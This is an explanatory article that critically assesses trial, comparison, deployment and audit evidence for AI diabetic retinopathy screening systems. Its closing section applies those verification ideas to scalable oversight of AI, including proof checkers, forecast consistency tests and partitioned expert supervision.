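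Abràmoff and colleagues also conclude that the system outperformed the experts. It found more cases, but it wrongly flagged 11.6% of the eyes without disease, compared with 0.2% for the experts. The experts would also have found more cases if they had accepted more false alarms, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the system or the experts get more information from a photograph.

The system missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, and the experts missed the same 14 and nine more. According to the paper, this was mainly because the lesions were outside the frame. But 12 of the 14 had macular edema, which affects the centre of the retina, so most of them were more likely missed because a flat photograph doesn't show depth.

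### The AEYE-DS trials

In August 2026 *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reported three trials of AEYE-DS, another system that the FDA has cleared to work without a clinician. Their design closely follows that of the IDx-DR trial, with inexperienced operators, participants who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and an outside reading centre that used stereo photographs and OCT. But AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye, and about 90% of participants did not need dilating drops.

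The first trial, AEYE-1, used a tabletop camera at seven US sites and one in Israel. AEYE-2 photographed 317 of the same people again with a handheld camera. AEYE-3 recruited new patients at five US sites and used only the handheld camera. The case counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Trial | Participants | Cases | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
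|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | 517 | 57 | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | 317 | 37 | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-3 | 362 | about 40 | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

The paper describes the trials as covering 1,210 patients, but this counts the AEYE-2 participants twice. Fewer than 900 different people took part.

All the results beat the targets of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. According to Innolitics, which summarises FDA files, the lower confidence limit had to meet the targets in the trial behind the first clearance. AEYE-1 passed that stricter test. Under the same rule, both handheld trials would have missed the sensitivity target, and AEYE-3 would also have missed the specificity target, because they had so few cases.

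The percentages for AEYE-1 also imply that the analysis included only 462 of the 517 participants. There is no worst-case calculation for the other 55. If five of them had disease that the system missed, its sensitivity would have been about 85% instead of 93%.

The paper's authors include staff from AEYE Health and a regulatory consultancy. Its first author, Zack Dvey-Aharon, is the company's contact on the FDA (2022) clearance record. Company authorship is common in trials of medical devices, and the outside reading centre limits how far it could affect the results. But it makes public registration more important, because readers can use the registry to check that the targets were set before the data were collected.

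The registration here is confusing. The FDA record lists a trial number that does not appear in the paper. According to a registry copy, BiotechHunter's *Efficacy and Safety of AEYE Diagnostic Screening (AEYE-DS) Software Device*, one of the two numbers in the paper belongs to a 601-person study that began in January 2024, after all three reported trials had ended. This may be a clerical error, but it makes the targets harder to check.

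The paper then compares the 93% sensitivity in AEYE-1 with the roughly 87% for IDx-DR, and calls AEYE-DS the first practical solution for such screening. With 57 cases in one trial and 198 in the other, the gap could easily be due to chance. The trials also enrolled different people. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns against comparing results between studies this way and recommends running the systems on the same data.

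### Seven systems on veterans' photographs

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, compared seven systems on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans who had attended screening in Seattle or Atlanta. They invited 23 companies. Five agreed, on condition that the results did not name them, and supplied the seven systems. Each company sent a computer loaded with its locked software. The researchers ran it without an internet connection, included even the poorest photographs, and erased the computer afterwards. None of the systems had been trained on these images.

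The seven systems tested already had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere. Veterans' clinics refer anyone with any retinopathy or an unusable photograph, so the systems had to do the same. Their sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificities from 60% to 84%, measured against the clinics' original grades.

Because the original graders could be wrong, the researchers also had three eye doctors regrade 735 visits. The doctors worked separately without seeing the original grades, and a retinal specialist settled their disagreements. Judged against these new grades, the original graders had 82% sensitivity and 84% specificity. Only one system, G, did about as well on both measures. Systems E and F had a higher sensitivity, 93%, but flagged healthy people more often.

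System A had the highest specificity, 90%, but missed a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy (11 of 43, inferred from the percentages). A health service that bought it because it produced few false alarms would have left some patients at risk of severe vision loss.

The original graders missed no gradable case of moderate or worse disease, but this result overstates their accuracy. To get enough severe cases, the researchers had picked 50 images from each of the original grades and added a run of consecutive visits. Proliferative disease appeared in only 0.6% of all visits, so nearly all such cases in the sample must have been selected because a grader had already recorded serious disease. Severe cases that the graders had passed as healthy had little chance of selection. This problem affects comparisons between software and people much more than comparisons between systems.

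### Eight systems in north-east London

Rudnicka and colleagues ran a larger comparison and named the companies. They invited 25 companies whose products had European approval or might soon have it, and eight took part. Their systems processed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in 2021 and 2022, and the analysis covered the 201,438 visits with complete grades. The systems ran on a secure server without access to the human grades, and none had been trained on images from this programme.

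The reference standard was the programme's final grade for the worse eye. A second grader had checked every visit at which the first grader found retinopathy, but only 10% of the others. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this partial checking may leave errors in the reference standard, and say that it makes the first graders look better than they are.

The table shows the results for each system, counted by visit.

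| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Specificity | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 60.2% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 39.9% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 74.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 80.9% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 86.5% | 22.8% |
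| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 32.7% |

The systems detected proliferative disease at similar rates but differed widely in specificity. Part of that gap reflects where each company set its cut-off, and six of the eight systems had a second setting that raised fewer false alarms. But some systems are better at this task. EyeArt found nearly as many referable cases as NEC while wrongly flagging far fewer people, and MONA beat Retmarker on both measures. Choosing between EyeArt and MONA is harder because it depends on how many extra photographs a programme is willing to have people grade to find more of the milder cases.

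Those milder cases largely determine the figures for referable disease. About 76% of the referable visits involved mild retinopathy with signs of disease in the macula, and the systems' sensitivity for this group ranged from 80% to 98%. English graders judge the macula by surrogate markers, so these figures don't show which system best detects swelling. The graders also knew each patient's vision, which can affect the grade, while the software had only the photographs. When the researchers also counted everyone with vision of 6/12 or worse as flagged, sensitivity for referable disease rose to between 87% and 99%.

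For the more serious grades, sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups and by up to seven points between age groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole, as the figures for four of the systems show.

| System | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
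| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 88.9% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 89.8% | 81.9% |

Most systems did worse in the oldest patients, but DRISTi did worst in the youngest. The systems also differed in which ethnic groups had more false alarms. Among patients without referable disease, DRISTi wrongly flagged 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients, while EyeArt wrongly flagged 36% and 48%. A fair result for one product is therefore no evidence that another is fair. These figures aren't adjusted for age, so some of the differences between ethnic groups could come from differences in age.

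Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that systems which match human graders on serious disease are safe for triage, in which people grade only the photographs the software flags. According to Retinal Physician, triage in England would remove about 1.7 million visits a year from the graders' queue with the best-performing system and about 572,000 with the worst. But nobody would normally look at a photograph the software had cleared. Of 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good vision, each system cleared between five and 24 that had led to an urgent referral.

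### Who stays out of a comparison

Of the 23 companies that Lee and colleagues invited to their American comparison, 18 did not take part. In the London comparison, 17 of the 25 invited companies did not take part. Companies that expect to do badly have a reason to decline, so the average product may be worse than these results suggest. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited to both comparisons and joined neither. AEYE Health was invited to the American one but did not take part. The systems with the best-known trials and laboratory results are therefore missing from the independent tests.

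Hiding the names in the American study may have persuaded some companies to join, but it makes the results less useful. A clinic can't find out whether it owns system A. Eyenuk, Retmarker and the makers of OphtAI took part in both studies, but outsiders can't tell whether their products improved in between.

Neither comparison can replace a trial, because both used stored photographs. IDx-DR can prompt the operator to take a better picture while the patient is still in the chair, and about a third of the participants in its trial needed at least one retake. A test on stored photographs leaves out this part of the system.

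### Other cameras, sites and versions

A trial supports a claim about one version of the software, used with one kind of camera on the kind of patients who enrolled. MedTech Dive reported that the first clearance for AEYE-DS covered only photographs from a single model of tabletop camera. The handheld successor to IDx-DR shows why such limits make sense. Its sensitivity, counted by patient, was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% for the original on a tabletop camera. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the cheaper camera could still find more disease overall, provided it reaches at least 7% more people. That is a reasonable argument for using it, but the original trial could not have shown how much less accurate the handheld version would be.

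AEYE-2 had photographs of the same people from two cameras, so it could have directly tested how changing the camera affects the system's answers. But the published results give only the totals for each camera, not how often the system's answer about a patient changed. A separate test of about 20 people per camera type did compare individual answers, but only between two cameras of the same model, and these agreed 97% to 98% of the time.

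Results can also differ between clinics that use the same camera. In the veterans' study, Atlanta routinely widened patients' pupils and Seattle did not. Photographs were unusable for 2.5% of visits in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle. When the systems cleared someone, they were right 91% to 98% of the time in Atlanta but only 78% to 91% in Seattle. Excluding unusable photographs, retinopathy was about as common in Seattle (13.7%) as in Atlanta (12.3%). Lee and colleagues suggest that it was twice as common in Seattle, but their figures include the unusable photographs. Photograph quality therefore probably explains much of the difference in the systems' results, although the patients differed too. Nearly half of those in Atlanta were African American, compared with an eighth in Seattle.

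Locking the model creates a problem because companies want to improve their software after the trial. The FDA record for AEYE-DS shows no pre-approved plan for later changes. Running a new trial for each version would be slow, so companies may reuse the old photographs. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* describes how EyeArt's maker compared a modified version with the previous one on stored images of 655 people from an earlier trial. Using the same photographs for both versions isolates the effect of the new software. But each time a company reuses the set, it has another chance to pick a version that happens to suit those patients, as in the example of the ten versions. The system that Rudnicka and colleagues tested was already version 3.0.0.

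A trial of 900 people can reveal little about rare failures, even in the version it tested. IDx-DR flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, but a system that missed one in six such patients would have about a 5% chance of flagging all 16. The system's only task was to detect diabetic eye disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma that an eye specialist might have noticed, and the system did not flag six of them.

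The system's answers went to the firm running the trial, not to the patients' doctors. The trial measured how often those answers were correct, but it could not show whether a flagged patient would get an appointment, attend it and keep more of their sight.

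## Deployments in clinics and checks after release

Once in use, a system has to work with the clinic's own cameras, lighting, staff and internet connection, and its answers affect patients. Google's retinopathy model found far more referable disease than Thailand's human graders when researchers ran it on stored photographs, but in Thai clinics it often gave no answer.

Nurses in Thailand normally photograph a patient's eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the result can take up to ten weeks. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Google's model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed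 nurses who used the model in 11 clinics.

Google's model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had set it to reject poor photographs to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Uploads were also slow, taking 60 to 90 seconds per image, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse described patients waiting since 6 a.m. in a clinic that could screen only ten people in its first two hours.

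Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses resented this when they thought the photograph looked healthy. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could take so much time and money. This could distort accuracy figures from these clinics. If the patients who stayed out of the study were mostly old and frail, for example, the remaining group would have clearer eyes than the clinic's usual patients.

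*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient with a rejected image. This is a sensible fix for visible disease, because a specialist can sometimes grade a photograph that the model rejects.

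A deployed system can fail a patient by giving a wrong answer, no answer, or a right answer that doesn't help the patient. Sensitivity and specificity, as researchers usually report them, measure only the first kind of failure.

### Wrong answers where disease is rare

A system can be as accurate in a clinic as it was in the laboratory and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues ran their own system for six months at a general practice in Western Australia (*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, 2018). Two nurses learned to use the camera over one to two weeks. Of the 216 patients with diabetes who visited the practice, 193 agreed to take part, and an ophthalmologist read all their photographs.

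The system flagged 17 people, but only two of them had disease serious enough for referral, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Its specificity was 92%, almost the same as the 93% it had achieved on stored images. The positive predictive value was low because only 1% of the patients had disease, compared with about a third of the images in collections of stored images. If a third of the practice's patients had needed a referral, the positive predictive value could have been about 86%.

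Most of the 15 false alarms had causes that an ophthalmologist can recognise. Six patients had drusen, deposits that look similar to exudates. In others, the system reacted to a dirty lens, uneven light at the edge of the image, or a sheen on the retina that it misclassified as exudates. Kanagasingam and colleagues therefore recommend that an ophthalmologist review each flagged photograph before the practice refers the patient. In this practice, that would have meant reviewing 17 people's photographs to avoid 15 needless referrals. If the finding had been one that people cannot see, the practice would have had to send all 17 for a second measurement, such as an OCT scan.

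The study provides little evidence about how often the system misses disease, because it included only two cases. A system that misses half of all cases would still have a one in four chance of finding both.

Some products are much less accurate than this one. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, researchers in northern India invited five companies to test their software on photographs of 250 people. One declined, and a product with FDA approval left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity. The other three had specificities ranging from 14% to 96%. The researchers chose the product with 96% specificity, although it had detected only 68% of eyes with retinopathy. The company then spent four months changing it, so the version used in a community health centre was not the one the researchers had validated.

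For that version, the study reports a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy. This can't be right, because the software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189, so it could have detected at most 66% of them. The researchers seem to have swapped sensitivity and specificity, which would make the sensitivity 64.7%. The software detected macular edema in nine of the 34 eyes where the graders had identified it from exudates.

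### No answer

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, where an ophthalmologist visits only once a week. The staff could not obtain images from 92 patients (10.5%), and IDx-DR could not analyse the images of another 228 (26.1%). It gave a result for the other 555 (63.4%).

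The table shows how often patients in different groups went without a result. Where the paper gives only the share of patients without an image, the share without a result is at least that high.

| Patients | Share without a result |
|---|---|
| All 875 | 37% |
| 47 photographed with a Zeiss camera instead of the usual Topcon | at least 40% |
| Those whose narrower pupil was under 3 mm | 68% |
| 20 with a cataract obscuring the left retina | 85% |
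| 16 with macular edema in the left eye | 88% |
| 63 with severe retinopathy in the left eye | at least 37% |

Some of these groups are very small, and the researchers measured pupils in only 141 patients. They also analyzed each factor on its own, so the figures don't separate the camera's effect from the operator's. One nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%, while a medical student got images from everyone. But the student needed practice. IDx-DR rejected 46.9% of the student's images on the first day and none by the fourth. After a break of more than six months during the pandemic, it rejected 18.8%.

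The hospital's rules worsened the overall figure. Staff did not use drops to widen pupils and could not retake a photograph once the software had rejected it. The trial that led to the system's US authorisation had allowed both. But the software rejected few images that ophthalmologists could grade when they later read the same set. Such images made up about 5% of all those available.

Who took the photographs also mattered in the United States. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on a study at Temple University in Philadelphia in which 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics. The eye clinics had a trained ophthalmic photographer. In primary care, medical assistants took the photographs, some of which showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall.

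Products also differ in how many photographs they reject. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* tested 21 products on the same photographs of 312 eyes, taken with a handheld camera. Five products rejected between 0.6% and 28.2% of them, and the other 16 apparently rejected none. A low rejection rate isn't by itself a sign of quality, as the ungradable cataract eyes in the Indian health centre showed.

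### How leaving out poor images flatters accuracy

Leaving patients without a result out of the calculation is simple but misleading, because they are often the people most likely to have the disease. Older patients, for example, have smaller pupils and cloudier lenses, and have often had diabetes for longer.

A hypothetical clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have referable disease. The software gives a result for 800 people, including 60 with the disease, and no result for 200, including 40 with the disease. Of those with a result, it flags 54 of the 60 with the disease and clears 703 of the 740 without it. Its measured accuracy depends on how the researchers count the 200 people without a result.

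| People without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 54 of 60 (90%) | 703 of 740 (95%) |
| Sent home | 54 of 100 (54%) | 863 of 900 (96%) |
| All referred | 94 of 100 (94%) | 703 of 900 (78%) |

All three rows describe the same software. A company could truthfully report the first row for the people who got a result, but no clinic would see those figures. If a clinic sent home the 200 people who got no result, it would miss nearly half of the cases. If it referred them all, it would find most of the cases but send 197 healthy people to a specialist instead of 37.

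The German study shows how much the results can change when patients without a software result are left out. Hunfeld and colleagues compared IDx-DR's grades with those of ophthalmologists who had examined the patients' eyes through widened pupils. The two grades matched exactly in 54.2% of patients with a software result, but in only 34.2% of everyone who had the eye examination. IDx-DR's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4% among patients with a result, but this figure excludes many people with severe disease because staff often could not photograph their eyes.

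Some of the mismatches were not the software's mistakes. The software gave a more severe grade than the ophthalmologist in 41.0% of patients with a result and a milder one in 4.8%. Ophthalmologists who examine eyes directly can miss disease that a reading centre finds in photographs, so some of the higher grades may have been right. In most of the 26 patients with milder grades, an ophthalmologist who read the photographs also gave a milder grade than the one from the eye examination, probably because the missing signs were outside the area photographed.

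*Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) reports a comparison of four commercial systems on retinal photographs of 689 people in Tanzania. Excluding poor images made every system look better. On all the images, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.9% to 93.7%. When the researchers excluded images that human graders had judged ungradable, the range rose to 91.2–96.6%, and the gap between the highest and lowest sensitivity narrowed from 9.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

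Patients can drop out at other stages too. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a 2026 study, began with 220 people. The researchers could use results from only 183, because the others did not have the follow-up examination used as the reference. In a second analysis, they excluded 62 of the remaining 336 images for poor quality, which removed another 20 people. That analysis covers at most 163 of the original 220, about three quarters.

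### Right answers that help nobody

A correct referral is useful only if the patient acts on it. At the Indian health centre, the researchers tried to phone 64 people one month after referring them, and reached 28. Only nine of the 28 had followed the advice, and five of those had gone to places without eye care services. The most common reason for not going was the harvest, mentioned by 11 people. Some of the 36 people they couldn't reach may have seen a doctor, so the true share who followed the advice is uncertain.

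Doctors can also overrule a correct answer. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, a system that proposes referrals for general practitioners to accept or reject. An expert ophthalmologist reread 328 cases that the software had proposed to refer but the practitioners had graded as mild. Without knowing the earlier grades, the ophthalmologist judged 306 of the cases (93%) referable. The practitioners' review of these cases had therefore mostly removed correct referrals, but the researchers had chosen potentially mild cases, so the rate may differ across all disagreements between practitioners and the software.

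They also examined the 180 cases, out of 22,962, that a practitioner had referred against the software's advice. Specialists found no retinopathy in 150 of them and disease graded moderate or worse in only three, one of which another ophthalmologist could not confirm. This is reassuring, but like any review of disagreements, it leaves out cases that both the software and the practitioner missed.

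Staff may rarely use a system even when it is available. *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened* (Nield, 2026) describes a Beijing clinic that researchers designed around AI from the start. After five months, staff used the AI process in only 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations. The researchers then made the process faster and reduced the number of clicks, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126. The rate of use rose about sixfold, for reasons that had little to do with the software's accuracy, but was still less than a quarter of examinations.

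### Accuracy in Thailand and benefit in Tanzania

Google's model performed well in the Thai clinics despite the problems there. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the model's accuracy in clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients received the model's recommendation during their visit. Retinal specialists in each region also read every image as a safeguard, and a separate panel of specialists set the reference standard.

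For vision-threatening retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 91.4% and the regional specialists' was 84.8%. Their specificities were 95.4% and 95.5%, so the model found more of the disease at nearly the same false-alarm rate. The gap also shows that a second look can do harm, because if the specialists could have cancelled the model's referrals, they might have cancelled some correct ones, as the practitioners using NaIA-RD did.

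These accuracy figures probably come from far fewer than 7,651 patients. The 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about as wide as a simple random sample of 750 would give, so the panel may have graded only some of the images. The study excluded people already diagnosed with severe disease and those whose eyes the staff could not photograph. Despite the model's high specificity, clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor vision as well as those with signs of disease.

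The study didn't establish whether an immediate result makes people more likely to attend, and the commentary *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* lists this as an unanswered question. A randomised trial in Tanzania has since tested it with 2,378 people across 24 hospitals, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's announcement *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Half had AI-supported screening and half had standard screening.

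People in the AI group got their result immediately and could discuss it face to face with a health worker. In the standard group, someone at a nearby hospital read the photographs, and patients got their results and advice by phone weeks later. Among people who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that attendees went after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

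The trial measured the software's benefit to patients rather than its accuracy. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, confirms that the aim was to raise attendance among people with "true referable diabetic retinopathy". That outcome doesn't count the healthy people whom the software flagged by mistake, so a machine that immediately told every patient to see a specialist might also have raised it, while sending many healthy people on an unnecessary journey.

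The design also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the conversation that followed. The AI made it possible to give advice on the spot, but a human grader in the same building might have achieved much the same result. The eight-week limit may also have favoured the AI group, because people in the standard group spent part of that time waiting for their results. A longer follow-up would show whether AI brought more people to the clinic or mainly brought them sooner. Even with AI, nearly two thirds of those who needed a specialist did not see one within eight weeks, and a visit is only one step towards saving their sight.

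Earlier trials found similar effects. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of people attended after an immediate AI-supported result and 39.6% after delayed human grading. In ACCESS, a trial with young people, 64% of those with abnormal results in the AI group later saw an eye-care provider, compared with 22% in the control group. Randomised trials of this kind are still so rare that *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a review, also accepted non-randomised studies.

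### An audit of a system in use

A trial ends, but cameras, staff and patients keep changing. To find out whether a system remains accurate, someone has to keep checking it. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, report an audit of ARDA, Google's retinopathy system, which had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They describe it as the first large audit of an approved AI device for eye disease after its release. It covered 45 sites, from rural vision centres to hospitals, between January 2019 and July 2023, and worked as follows:

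1. About once a quarter, the auditors drew roughly 400 images at random from all those that ARDA had processed, including images from users outside this group of hospitals.
2. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 in the United States, graded each image and tried to resolve any disagreement.
3. The auditors kept only images on which all three reached a consensus. For the Indian hospitals, this left 4,537 images from 4,537 patients.
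4. They compared the agreed grade with ARDA's and also checked whether ARDA's result would have led to a referral.

The random sample is the most valuable part of this procedure because it includes patients ARDA had cleared. The ophthalmologists had to look at the images even though most showed no retinopathy.

They found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 images. Among gradable images, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for these stages. It graded four of the patients too mildly, as moderate, but that was still enough for a referral. All 146 patients would have been referred.

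ARDA also rejected many images, as Google's system had in Thailand. It judged 20.9% ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. The clinics referred patients with ungradable images, which appears to have caught some of the severe cases. The reported sensitivity implies that ARDA graded only about 133 of the 146 and rejected the images of the other 13 or so. The perfect result therefore depended on both the software and the clinics' referral rule. A clinic that sent people home after a failed photograph would have missed some of those patients.

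That safety came with many referrals. Based on the sampled images alone, ARDA would have referred at least 36% of the patients, more than half of them because of an ungradable image. It rejected about a third of the images from people over 60. Brant and colleagues say that each clinic could adjust the threshold for image quality. Lowering it would mean fewer needless trips, but ARDA would then have to grade the images it is most likely to get wrong.

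### What the audit could not detect

By the 3/*n* rule, finding no misses among 146 cases still allows a true miss rate of about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that clinics have referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. Among that many people, a 2% miss rate would leave about 450 without a referral. The estimate of 22,200 may be slightly too high, because it applies the rate of severe disease in gradable images (3.7%) to everyone ARDA screened. The 146 cases made up 3.2% of all the sampled images, and applying that rate instead would give about 19,300 people, although some of the ungradable images must have come from people with severe disease too.

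Quarterly sampling should in principle reveal a sudden problem, such as a badly adjusted camera, but the sample from these hospitals contained only about eight severe cases per quarter. If ARDA had started to miss one in ten severe cases, there would be a 43% chance that a quarter's sample contained no misses. The main results also combine all the quarters, sites and cameras, so they can't show whether accuracy changed over time or was worse at one clinic. A larger sample would help, as would choosing extra images from patients at high risk, provided the auditors corrected for the extra images when calculating the overall rates.

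Dropping images without a consensus probably made ARDA look better. Three ophthalmologists are most likely to disagree about faint lesions and borderline grades, which are also hard for software. The size of the effect depends on how many images the auditors dropped for this reason. If these included even one severe case that ARDA had failed to refer, keeping it would have changed the result from no missed severe cases to one in 147. The auditors could have kept these images and reported the results twice, once with every disputed case counted in ARDA's favour and once with every one counted against it.

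The audit was less reassuring about macular edema. Brant and colleagues counted 398 cases of severe retinopathy, edema or both, and ARDA would have left 3.7% of them, or about 15 people, without a referral. All of these people had been judged to have edema, but the ophthalmologists based that judgment on hard exudates near the macula, which are a poor guide to whether the retina is swollen. Some of the 15 may have had no swelling, while other patients with swollen retinas but clean photographs would have been counted as healthy.

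Adding more graders or images would not solve this. The cameras also captured only the central 45 degrees of the retina, so both ARDA and the ophthalmologists could miss disease near the edge. Brant and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that the screening sites had no OCT scanners. An audit could work around the lack of scanners by inviting a random sample of patients, including those ARDA had cleared, to a hospital that has one. If 300 cleared patients had scans and none had swelling, the true rate among cleared patients would probably be below 1%. The auditors would have to pay for travel and follow up with people who did not come, because the patients who find it hardest to reach a hospital may also have the most advanced disease.

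## Applying the checks to other AI systems

AI systems now write proofs, software and forecasts that the people responsible for them often cannot judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks where the supervisor could not judge the answer unaided. Most of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but an ophthalmologist faces the same difficulty when a model flags a retina that looks healthy.

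Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, uses chess to show how expert scoring fails. Starting in 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs correctly for decades by grading their moves. By the late 1990s, a move that a grandmaster marked as a mistake might have been the winning one. Chess avoided the problem because programs can play each other, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Medicine has no such contest, so someone would have to check which patients were later diagnosed to confirm that a model had detected cancers too faint for any doctor to see.

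To use the retinal checks on another AI system, researchers therefore need an equivalent of the OCT scan or the later diagnosis, and some fields already have one.

### Proof checkers and resolved forecasts

Mathematics has the best tool for this, the proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. Because a program checked every step, people can accept the result without following the agents' reasoning or trusting them.

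A proof checker is better than OCT in one respect, because it settles each case without anyone having to choose a cut-off. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, a one-line statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. For a claim such as "this software is secure", writing the formal statement may be the hardest part, and a valid proof of the wrong statement would reveal little about whether the software is secure.

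Forecasts can be checked against later outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for AI systems as well as people and scores the forecasts once the answers are known. This check has the same limits as it does for predicting heart attacks from the retina. A good record on questions that resolve within months is little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2040 will be.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a partial test for answers that nobody can check yet, which is to ask a model related questions and look for contradictions. If a model gives a 70% chance that something will happen by 2040 and a 45% chance that it won't, at least one of the numbers is wrong whatever happens. The paper reports contradictions in GPT-4's forecasts and in the output of a chess program far stronger than any human, which gave different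 scores to equivalent positions.

A contradiction proves that there is an error, but passing the check is only weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that answered 50% to both of those questions would pass. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by some of the same researchers, later reported that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate once the questions resolved. Consistency can therefore give a rough idea of which forecaster to prefer before the outcomes are known.

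### Experts who can only rule answers out

A specialist can often reject an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but not know what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such rejections.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each of the *K* options belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. Usually the answer is no, which rules out one option. If the AI chose the correct answer, it can't have chosen the ruled-out option. If it chose a wrong answer, there is a one in *K* − 1 chance that the specialist ruled out that same option. So if *m* is the share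 of these questions on which the AI chose the ruled-out option, its accuracy *A* is:

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *m*

Suppose each of 300 questions has four options, and specialists have ruled out one option on each. If the AI chose the ruled-out option 20 times, *m* is 6.7% and the estimated accuracy is 80%.

But each rejection carries less information than a full answer, so the estimate needs *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) rejections to be as precise as it would be with *n* full answers. That is 3.5 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many for a test with 16 options on which the AI is right 20% of the time.

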